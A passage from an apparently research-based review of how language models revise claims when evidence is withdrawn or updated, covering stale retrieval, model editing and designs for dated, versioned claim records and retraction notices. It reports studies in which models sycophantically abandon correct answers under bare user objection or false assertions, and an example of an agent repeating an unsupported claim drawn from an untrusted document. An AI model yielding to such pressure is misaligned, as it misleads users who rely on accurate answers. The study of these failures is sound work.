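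This suggests that models may over-withdraw because they react to a notice removing one support as they do to contrary advice, even though the notice is not evidence against the conclusion. Nobody has tested this directly, but Llama 3.1 8B shows both tendencies. It took back no more than 26% of its mistakes, and in Park and colleagues' FOLIO task it gave the right answer in only 16% of the cases where the answer should have stayed the same, although it may have got some of those wrong from the start. On the candidate task it kept the right answer 91% of the time, so over-withdrawal depends heavily on the task.

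A developer can't correct both faults by making a system generally more or less willing to change its conclusions, because a more willing system would drop more sound conclusions and a less willing one would keep more of its mistakes.

### Objections without evidence

Users often say that an answer is wrong without giving a reason. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of the objection from the effect of any alternative answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5 7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then replied to the same answers with different follow-up messages.

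| What the user does next | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
| Says that the answer is correct | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| States the correct answer | 10 | 57 | 83% |

An objection with no reasons given halved Qwen's accuracy. In ordinary use, an objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, because people presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Tran objected to every answer, so the objections in this experiment were not evidence of error. Qwen should have defended its correct answers on Brandom's account of assertion, but it abandoned 60% of them.

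The user's suggestion, true or false, mattered more than whether the user called the answer wrong. Tran found the same pattern in models from several developers. Models corrected at least four times as many mistakes when the user stated the correct answer as when the user asked again or agreed.

After the model had repeated an answer once, Tran also invited it to abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong and 62% of those it had got right. If it left its other answers unchanged, about 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones remained, so accuracy among the answers it gave rose from 58% to about 90%. That trade-off might suit a drug reference, but not a general assistant, because the model gave up most of its correct answers.

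Larger models also change their answers when challenged, though less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers and asserting a false alternative changed 15–34%. Even OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, gave in to false claims in 18% of trials. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put similar challenges to four leading models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models abandoned correct answers while others kept them, and their initial accuracy did not explain the difference.

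Extended reasoning seems to help models keep to their answers when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine reasoning models did this significantly better than GPT-4o. Most of the reasoning models averaged between 95% and 99% accuracy over repeated rounds of challenge, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

Newer models are also firmer in general. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, tested 60 models from 13 companies in scripted conversations where a user makes the same demand four times. Models that scored higher on a public capability index gave in less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 in the original scenes and −0.69 in a later set. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.) Capability and release date are so closely correlated that Parikh couldn't tell which of them matters.

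This is only limited good news for factual questions, because only two of the nine scenes concern facts. In one, a user who says he teaches mathematics insists that 5 × 9 is 54, and in the other, a parent insists that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere. The rest involve requests such as writing a false doctor's note or endorsing a plan to quit work and trade shares. In all nine scenes the model should hold its position, so a model that never changed it would get a perfect score, even though it would fail to correct an outdated answer.

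### Old and new versions of a fact

Users seldom supply the right answer, but a search can. When Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence that contained the answer, they corrected 67–76% of their persistent mistakes. They corrected at most 12% when the sentence did not contain the answer. A search may also return both the old and new versions of a fact, and the model then has to choose between them.

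Earlier research, such as the 2024 benchmark ClashEval, mostly examined conflicts between a retrieved document and what a model had learned in training. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) summarizes this work as showing that models resolve conflicting evidence unreliably, and instead examines conflicts within a system's stored material.

StaleBench contains 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, taken from the public database Wikidata. For example, the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for Bora-Hansgrohe and later for TotalEnergies. A question about his current team matches both statements equally well. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the 468 test questions.

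Murshed then compared two ways of storing the facts, one that kept old versions and one that overwrote them. For every question, both methods returned the same statement first, and it was current 98.9% of the time. When old versions were kept, they usually appeared further down the list. Two models answered the questions from the top five results.

| Model that reads the results | Old versions present, no dates | Old versions removed, no dates | Old versions present, with dates | Old versions removed, with dates |
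|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the outdated statements lowered the models' accuracy by 65.6 and 29.5 percentage points. Two undated sentences about Sagan don't show which team came later, and a careful reader would decline to choose, so it would be unfair to blame the drop on poor reasoning. Once the year was visible, both models nearly always chose correctly. Without dates, Qwen apparently chose by position, since reversing the order of the results substantially changed its accuracy in another test. The larger models in Gracia's study had likewise tended to pick whichever unlabelled passage came second.

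Giving a model the dates or order of its evidence does not always prevent outdated answers. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) used a list of 455 numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. In their main experiment, the prompt explained this rule. For each of 74 questions, they gave the model four statements, including the current fact. When the other three were unrelated, both models they tested answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete answer.

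Retrieving more text made the problem worse. Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% when a keyword search could return up to 512 tokens instead of 64 (a token is roughly a short word), even though the retrieved text always included the newest statement.

These models may have failed where StaleBench's succeeded because of what they had learned in training. Poikarayil and colleagues' updates are invented, and the statements they replace are often true. One early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "update" names Thomas Kyd. The model therefore had to follow a list that contradicted what it had learned. The researchers acknowledge that this mixes two possible causes of failure, but real corrections can create the same conflict. For a model trained before October 2026, a retrieved page about the faster multiplication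 algorithm would contradict nearly everything it had learned on the subject.

### When nobody says that a fact has changed

In both of those experiments, the new statement directly replaces the old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that a system has to infer. For example, a user says she enjoys cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions that she has broken her leg. She never says she has stopped cycling, but an assistant that suggests a bicycle route for that week has failed to infer that she has.

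The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, which the researchers embedded in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. They used three kinds of question for each scenario. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third requests something that depends on the new fact, such as a plan for this week's commute, without mentioning either fact.

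| System | Recognises that the old fact has lapsed | Rejects the outdated assumption | Acts on the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 59% | 3.8% | 31% | 31.3% |
| LightMem, with GPT-4o mini | 37% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |

Gemini, the best of the existing systems, usually identified a fact as outdated when the question raised the issue, but accepted the same fact in most cases where the user assumed it was true. This matters for published evidence too, because people rarely ask whether a study still stands and are more likely to ask how to apply it.

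Some of the benchmark's right answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into her boot. The system has to infer that she no longer lives in Portland, but she might be on holiday. Keeping the old fact and marking it as doubtful would be reasonable, so the low scores probably overstate the failure somewhat.

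### Finding the newer fact or applying it

Systems can fail to find the newer fact or fail to use it, and in these experiments they failed more often at using it. The clearest evidence comes from LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves notes for a language model. When a question asked directly about the old fact or took it for granted, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time. When it did, the final answer was still wrong for 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the questions that took the old fact for granted. Poikarayil and colleagues' model had the newest statement in every case and was still wrong more often than right.

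The failure can begin when the system stores the new fact. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the old note it affected in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update, so it kept both versions as if both were current. A prototype by Chao and colleagues that determines whether an old note still holds when new evidence arrives scored 68% overall.

Finding the newer fact becomes harder when the wording varies. With StaleBench's original statements, which repeated each person's full name, similarity search ranked a current statement first for 46% of questions. That share fell to 11% when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Similarly, a news report about a retraction may refer to a trial by its lead author, its hospital or the name of the drug, and a system has to recognise that these all refer to the same study.

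A developer can tell the two failures apart by giving the model the correct, clearly dated statement by hand. If the answer is then right, the search or the labelling was at fault. If it is still wrong, better retrieval won't help, and the developer has to remove the old version or train the model to use the new one.

### From test questions to published evidence

The tasks in these experiments are much simpler than judging a scientific claim. Most allow only one short answer, so a model can't qualify a claim or report that the evidence for it has weakened. None of the scores in Park and colleagues' tables would be higher for a model that kept its conclusion but became less confident in it.

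Most of the detailed results come from small open models, partly because researchers can inspect their activations. Yang and Jia excluded models that reason at length, since these often correct themselves. STALE includes leading models, but only from early 2026. Newer models resist pressure better, but this doesn't show that they handle withdrawn support better. Larger models didn't always do better in Park and colleagues' sample. Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate 17% of the time, compared with 29% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

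The withdrawal notices are also unrealistically helpful. Park and colleagues quote the exact statement they are withdrawing, directly below the evidence that contains it. A journal's notice names a paper, and the system has to work out which of its own claims relied on that paper and what else supports them. The notice may be on another website, may leave the data unchallenged, or may never appear. StaleBench deliberately excludes retractions, and the changes in STALE concern people's daily lives.

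A researcher could build a more realistic test from Xu and colleagues' data, because their reanalyses largely show the right response to each retraction. The researcher could give a current system the original trials, put the retraction notices on separate pages, and ask for its conclusion before and after the retractions.

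## Designs for dating, versioning and withdrawing an AI system's claims

Models often fail to revise their claims correctly when the evidence changes, so a developer who learns of a retraction cannot rely on the model to work out the consequences. The developer can update the model's weights, update the documents the system retrieves, or add a check on each answer before the user sees it.

### Editing the weights

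*Model editing* changes a model's weights to correct one fact without retraining the model. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*", and adjust the weights until the model gives the new object. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, describes the main methods. ROME, from 2022, treats part of one layer as a matrix W that turns a representation k of the subject into a representation of what the model has learned about it. It then looks for a small change Δ such that

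(W + Δ)k = v*,

where v* produces the new answer. AlphaEdit, from 2025, also requires Δ to have no effect on a sample of knowledge that should stay the same.

A correct edit has to change related claims too. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to name a new sibling for the musician Prince. The model should then change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, but keep its answer about Prince's mother.

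Singh compared several methods on RippleEdits, a benchmark of such related questions, using 100 edits on each of two small models.

| Where the new fact goes | GPT-J 6B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Into the model's input, as text | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| Into a side memory (WISE) | 34.3% | 14.2% |
| Into a table beside the model (INLAY) | 22.5% | 28.7% |
| Into the weights (AlphaEdit) | 14.1% | 16.8% |
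| Into the weights (ROME) | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Nowhere (unedited model) | 7.4% | 15.2% |

On Qwen, ROME did slightly worse than making no edit. Supplying the fact as text worked best on both models but scored below 50%.

Edits also fail on the corrected fact itself more often than early results suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on ordinary questions that a Llama 2 model had got wrong. On average the edited model answered 38.5% correctly, while earlier studies reported about 96%. Those studies fed the model the correct words of the answer as it wrote, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer, which hid later mistakes. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, as a developer who follows retractions would have to, average success fell to about 10%.

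Training a model on many documents changes it more thoroughly than editing it or giving it instructions. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked for code for a smart oven, or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. A model edited with AlphaEdit rarely applied the false temperature to such tasks. A model that had the claim in its instructions applied it, but often gave it up when a second model argued against it. A model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents that took a claim for granted applied the claim and usually defended it, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge such as the law of gravity.

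Because the claims were false, a model that gave them up under challenge was moving towards the truth. But a model may give up a genuine correction just as easily if it contradicts most of what the model learned in training. Deep training has the opposite drawback, because if a journal later withdraws the correction too, the developer has to remove a claim that the model now defends.

### What a rational edit would require

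Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what a model should believe after an edit, and list twelve open problems. Several concern information that an edit leaves out. An instruction to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" gives no source, so the model cannot judge how far to trust it. The instruction also doesn't specify how confident the model should be in the new answer. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without changing the other.

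The consequences of a new fact can also be unclear. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Withdrawals regularly create this problem, because a retracted paper seldom supplies a new answer. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, an editor would have to decide what the model should say about where the prime minister lives. The usual editing methods need a new object to replace the old one, so they can perform a revision but have no natural way to perform a contraction, which removes a claim without replacing it.

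Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right response to an edited fact is known exactly. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts and added regularities, for instance that people who studied at a school of architecture are likely to be architects. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. If an edit changes where somebody studied, the Bayesian model gives the new probability of each occupation. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. Editing therefore fell short of a clear standard even in a simple world, and nobody has such a standard for medicine or law, where experts disagree about how strongly one fact supports another.

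### Changing the documents or checking the answer

A developer can date, replace or remove a document without disturbing anything else. Singh's INLAY applies the same idea to single facts. It stores each correction as a row in a table beside an unchanged model, and deleting the row removes the correction completely. The system must still decide which questions each row applies to, and common benchmarks barely test this. Among 1,689 questions from three of these benchmarks, Singh found none where the only right response was to ignore the stored correction, so a system that applied its corrections far too widely could still score well.

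Changing the documents leaves the old answer in the weights, so it helps to add a gate like Jülich's, which checks the claims in a draft before the user sees them. The gate is useful only if it judges those claims accurately. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a checker in commercial use accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled as unsupported. A simpler check that compared answers directly with the evidence accepted only 41 of them, but it also rejected more of the supported answers.

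The best-supported way to withdraw a claim is to change the stored evidence at once, check high-stakes answers against it, and leave the model's weights unchanged until the next round of training. To do this, the system needs a record of what it claims and why.

### What a claim record contains

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | One statement that can be true or false by itself |
| Scope | The people, places or conditions it covers |
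| Validity period | The dates between which it holds in the world |
| Record date | The date of the public record on which the verdict rests |
| Entry time | When the system stored this version |
| Sources | The supporting documents, with their versions and current status |
| Standard | How strong the evidence has to be |
| Model version | The model and instructions that produced the verdict |
| Status | Asserted, qualified, withdrawn, denied or undetermined |
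| Replaces | The previous version, and the reason for the change |

The sources field should show which documents together are enough to support a claim. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (Miracle, Georgiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing several alternative justifications for each claim and listing separately any assumption for which nobody has found evidence. The design is for a company's internal knowledge and gives each claim one of five statuses: proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded. A claim that loses all its support becomes retracted but stays in the archive. If the support returns, the claim goes back only to "proposed", and a person has to accept it again. This is more cautious than Doyle's program, which restores a conclusion automatically. The paper's experiments measure how well the system finds relevant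 material, so they don't show whether the statuses work.

The record includes the model version because the model itself can cause an error. If a developer discovers that one version misread tables in medical papers, they can use this field to find every verdict that needs rechecking.

Databases that track change over time record when a fact was true separately from when it was entered, usually as *valid time* and *transaction time*. Suppose an almanac's editors learned on 10 May 1931 that the Empire State Building had overtaken the Chrysler Building as the tallest building on 1 May. They would enter the change on 10 May, with a valid time starting on 1 May. A reader who asks which building was tallest on 5 May should then get the Empire State Building, while one who asks what the almanac listed that day should get the Chrysler Building. A database with only one date per fact can answer only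 one of these questions, and the second is needed to judge whether a system's earlier answer was justified when it was given.

Tiltack and colleagues distinguish the last date the evidence covers from the date someone verified the result. If a team searches the literature in January and an editor approves the verdict in March, the verdict doesn't cover studies published in February.

### One verdict in three versions

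Suppose a medical reference system keeps this record for the claim that hydroxyethyl starch increases deaths among critically ill patients, compared with other fluids. The system starts from the pooled result of all 35 trials, whose confidence interval just touched "no effect", and removes Boldt's seven trials only when journals retract them. The real reviewers excluded those trials without waiting for retractions. The dates after February 2013 are invented, and the example assumes that no new trials appeared.

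| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record date | February 2013 | March 2014 | March 2014 |
| Entry time | 1 March 2013 | 10 March 2014 | 5 June 2014 |
| Sources | 35 trials | 28 trials, with the seven retracted ones marked | The same 28 trials |
| Standard | Conventional 95% interval excludes "no effect" | The same | Wider interval, valid for repeated updates |
| Status | Undetermined | Asserted | Qualified |
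| Replaces | Nothing | Version 1, because of the retractions | Version 2, because of the stricter standard |
| Answer to a user | "Trials have not settled whether starch increases deaths." | "Starch increases deaths." | "Trials suggest that starch increases deaths." |

The claim, scope, validity period and model version stay the same throughout. The validity period has no end date because a claim about a treatment's effect doesn't expire the way a claim about which building is tallest does.

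The evidence doesn't change between versions 2 and 3, so the record date stays at March 2014 while the entry time moves to June. If the entry had only one date, a reader would conclude that new evidence had appeared in the spring. If it omitted the standard, the reader would see the same 28 trials supporting two different verdicts with no explanation. An auditor investigating an answer from May 2013 can retrieve version 1 and confirm that the system was right not to assert the claim then.

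### Tracing claims to independent sources

A record of sources lets a system find the claims that a retraction affects. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) design such a record for AI agents that keep notes between conversations. In their example, an agent reads an untrusted document stating that the user prefers to make data public. The agent later summarizes the document in the user's profile, and in another conversation it makes the unsupported claim, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

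The proposed remedy is a graph in which each piece of evidence and each claim has a type, a validity period and a list of the items it came from. The types include observed events, reports by named people, interpretations and hypotheses. The rules never allow unverified text to be classified as an observed event, however often the agent summarises it.

The graph also provides a test of independence. Let R(u) be the set of original sources to which item u traces back. Two items u and v are independent if

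R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

Two pieces of evidence count as independent if each has at least one accepted source and they have none in common. Five web pages that repeat one press release therefore count once. But the test relies on recorded information, so two trials that share patient data will pass as independent if nobody recorded the overlap.

The system revokes a source by adding a notice to the graph, without deleting anything. A claim keeps its support as long as at least one set of unrevoked sources satisfies the declared policy. If a claim has two supporting trials and one is retracted, the claim keeps its support if the policy requires one sound trial, but loses it if the policy requires two independent ones.

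He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they wrote themselves. In 19, releasing the claim without a qualification would have been wrong, for example because a permission had expired or two summaries came from the same chat. The rules blocked 17 of these claims and attached a qualification to the other two, where sources conflicted. The rules released all five well-supported claims, including one that had lost a source but still had two independent ones. A simpler rule that checked only source labels let through 18 of the 19 claims that should have been blocked or qualified.

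The same people wrote the rules and the cases. The claims in the cases were already structured, so no language model had to extract them from prose. The result shows that the program follows its specification on those cases. The design also covers only claims about the agent, its user and their relationships. Extending it to medicine would require recording the sources of a very large number of claims that models now draw from their weights.

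### Passing a withdrawal on to dependent claims

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, study what should happen to an agent's conclusions and plans when a note they depend on becomes outdated. For example, an agent notes that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concludes that the hotel is a good choice, and plans a trip around it. Then it learns that the hotel is full. PACMI marks the old note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the plan as historical only. A similar note that didn't depend on the old one remains active.

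On 300 questions about 100 such cases, PACMI answered 99% correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Nearly all the difference came from questions worded as if the outdated fact were still true, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%. Much of this advantage comes from a separate step that checks each question for outdated assumptions, since accuracy fell to 83% without it.

The evidence for the cascade itself is weaker. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old notes, and the model's input held up to five items, so it usually included the new evidence anyway. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between notes by hand and used the same simple chain in every case. A larger store with missing links would be a much harder test.

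One comparison in the experiment shows the risk of overwriting notes. A system that rewrote its notes in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which kept the old notes, answered all of them correctly.

PACMI doesn't look for other support before it downgrades a claim. If the first of two drug trials were retracted, it would mark the conclusion as needing verification even though the second trial still supported it. That is acceptable if somebody then checks the conclusion. If the system stops using such claims instead, it will repeat the over-withdrawal that Park and colleagues found in language models. The rule from He and Yu avoids this by searching for a surviving set of sources. A developer could apply it to every claim that PACMI flags.

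Valletta, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-CTI*, apply versioning to a whole collection of claims. Their system stores claims that AI models extract from reports on cyberattacks, such as "this sentence describes stolen passwords". It keeps every extracted claim in a permanent history and shows analysts a smaller *trusted view*. A claim enters that view only with a recorded reason, which may be a human annotation, an analyst's review, or agreement between different extraction systems. If a developer revokes a source or an extraction system, the program recalculates the support for the affected claims and publishes a new version of the view, which may omit some of them. Analysts can still open an older version and see why it included a claim.

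Valletta and colleagues found that requiring more agreement between AI systems made the accepted claims more accurate but excluded more correct ones. They ran six combinations of search and language models on 65 reports. Under the loosest requirement for agreement, 25.3% of the accepted claims matched the human annotations, and the system found 88.2% of the claims the annotators had marked. When all six had to agree, 90.6% of the accepted claims matched, but the system found only 16.3% of the marked ones.

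### Claims that expire when their basis changes

Software offers a more exact way to detect an outdated claim. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, attach claims such as "the tests pass" to a fingerprint of the code they describe. The fingerprint is a *hash*, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. For a module m, it covers the module's own content and the fingerprints of everything m depends on:

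F(m) = H(content of m, F of each module that m uses).

Modules that depend on each other share one fingerprint. When the fingerprint F(m) changes, the claim is stale and somebody has to run the tests again. Staleness is separate from the claim's status, so a reviewer's old approval stays on record but doesn't count until the new test.

Tiwari and colleagues simulated random changes to four modules in each of five public software projects. Assay required rechecking 7.9% to 81.9% of claims, depending on how closely the modules were connected. A fingerprint of the whole project would have required rechecking every claim. A fingerprint of each module alone would have missed 23% to 68% of the necessary checks, because it ignores changes in the code the module uses. Assay can also miss some, because its parser doesn't find every dependency.

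A developer could compute a similar fingerprint for a medical verdict from its sources and the other verdicts it relies on. A program can read most of the dependencies in code, but a paper may rely on another study without making clear how much. Because a retraction may leave a paper's text unchanged, the fingerprint would also have to include the paper's status in a database such as Crossref's. It would still miss problems that no journal has registered.

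### Telling people who already have the answer

All these designs correct only the system's future answers. A doctor who received version 1 or 2 of the starch verdict still has it, perhaps copied into a hospital protocol. Under Caponetto's account, a retraction has to reach its audience, so updating the record doesn't retract what the system told that doctor.

| Method | Whom it reaches | Privacy | Cost | Risk of alarm |
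|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public change log | People who look | Needs no user data | Low | Low |
| Notice in a later conversation | Users who come back | Needs a link between old answers and claims | Moderate | Moderate |
| Direct notification | Users with working contact details | Needs a list of who received which claim | High | High |

A public log is inexpensive and gives journalists and researchers a record to check, but like Crossref's button on a PDF, it helps only people who use it. A notice in a later conversation reaches people who never consult a log, but a user who asked once about a drug dose may not return before taking the drug. Of the three methods, only direct notification can reach that user in time.

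Sending corrections to users is also the most intrusive design, because a company that wants to correct a claim about an HIV drug needs to know which customers asked about HIV drugs, and anyone who sees the message learns it too. In a related leak that He and Yu describe, refusing access to a medical record confirms that the record exists. A developer can reduce the problem by storing only claim numbers inside each saved conversation. When the user reopens the conversation, the software on their device can compare those numbers with the public log, without a central list of who asked what. This protects privacy but delays the correction until the user comes back.

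The developer cannot directly contact many of the people who received an answer. A business that builds its own product on the model may be the only one with its users' addresses, so its contract would have to require it to pass corrections on. People who got the answer from a friend or a copied document can learn of the change only from the log or the news.

Whether to send a notice depends on its expected benefit. Let q be the chance that a recipient still relies on the old answer, r the chance that they read the notice and act on it, H the harm this prevents, and c the cost of the notice, including needless worry. Sending it is worthwhile when

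q × r × H > c.

If one recipient in 50 still relies on the answer and half of them would act on a notice, sending it is justified only when the harm is more than 100 times the cost of the notice. A wrong drug dose easily meets this condition, but an outdated answer about the tallest building doesn't. For starch, the change from version 1 to version 2 could justify writing to doctors who treat critically ill patients. The change to version 3 needs only a log entry, because the kidney results are still a reason not to use starch.

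The wording of a withdrawal notice also affects how alarmed readers are. A patient who reads that "the evidence for your medicine has been withdrawn" may stop taking the medicine, even though nobody has shown that it doesn't work. The notice should state whether the system is withdrawing its claim or denying it, and what the reader should do in the meantime.

Documented practice only partly covers the dating, versioning and withdrawal of claims. OpenAI keeps a public history for its mathematics manuscripts, and Anthropic publishes dated versions of the instructions for its chat products, but a user can't look up an old answer in either. No major chatbot developer appears to have documented a system for telling users that an earlier answer is no longer supported by the evidence.

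### Complete records of wrong answers

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) propose a standard format for such records in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*. They point out that a record can be complete, signed and verifiable even when the answer it describes is wrong. A signature shows only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed.

The record may also misstate what the answer depended on. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research in which up to 57% of citations didn't reflect the material the model had relied on. An earlier version of their own software cut the passage with the correct answer out of the model's input in 118 of 221 selected cases. A log of retrieved documents could still have listed the right source each time. If a journal retracts a source that the model cited but didn't use, removing the source may not change the answer. Developers can test whether an answer depends on a source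 by altering the source and asking again. When Ozturk and Aydiner did this, all five answers followed the altered source, but the sample was small and they didn't complete the planned test.

Accurate parts can also add up to a misleading whole. Tiltack and colleagues describe a claim that an editor approves and somebody then rewords. The evidence, analysis and approval are genuine, but they apply to the earlier wording. Their protocol therefore requires a new approval for each exact version. This keeps an approval from carrying over to a different claim, but it can't correct a mistaken approval.

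Most of these designs need separate claims, but chatbots write prose, so the claims have to be extracted, and this is another weak point. Valletta and colleagues cite a comparison of more than forty methods for extracting attack techniques from security reports. Performance levelled off at an F1 score of about 70%, where F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that a method finds. Security reports are unusually technical, so the figure may not carry over to medicine, but a system cannot later withdraw a claim it failed to extract. For high-stakes subjects, a developer can instead have the system write its answer from existing claim records. He and Yu note that fixed templates avoid free-form extraction for the fields they cover. The answers will be stiffer, which seems acceptable for a drug dose but not for casual conversation.

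Users may also stop reading the notices. Valletta and colleagues mention that security analysts already get too many false alarms, and a chatbot that reported every retraction would soon create the same problem. Most of the results that Xu and colleagues rechecked still held after the retractions, so most notices would report that nothing important had changed. Each needless message lowers r, the chance that the recipient acts on the next one. If r falls from 50% to 10%, a warning has to prevent five times as much harm to be worth sending. The system should recheck a claim whenever one of its sources changes, but contact people only when the verdict changes in a way that could affect what they do.
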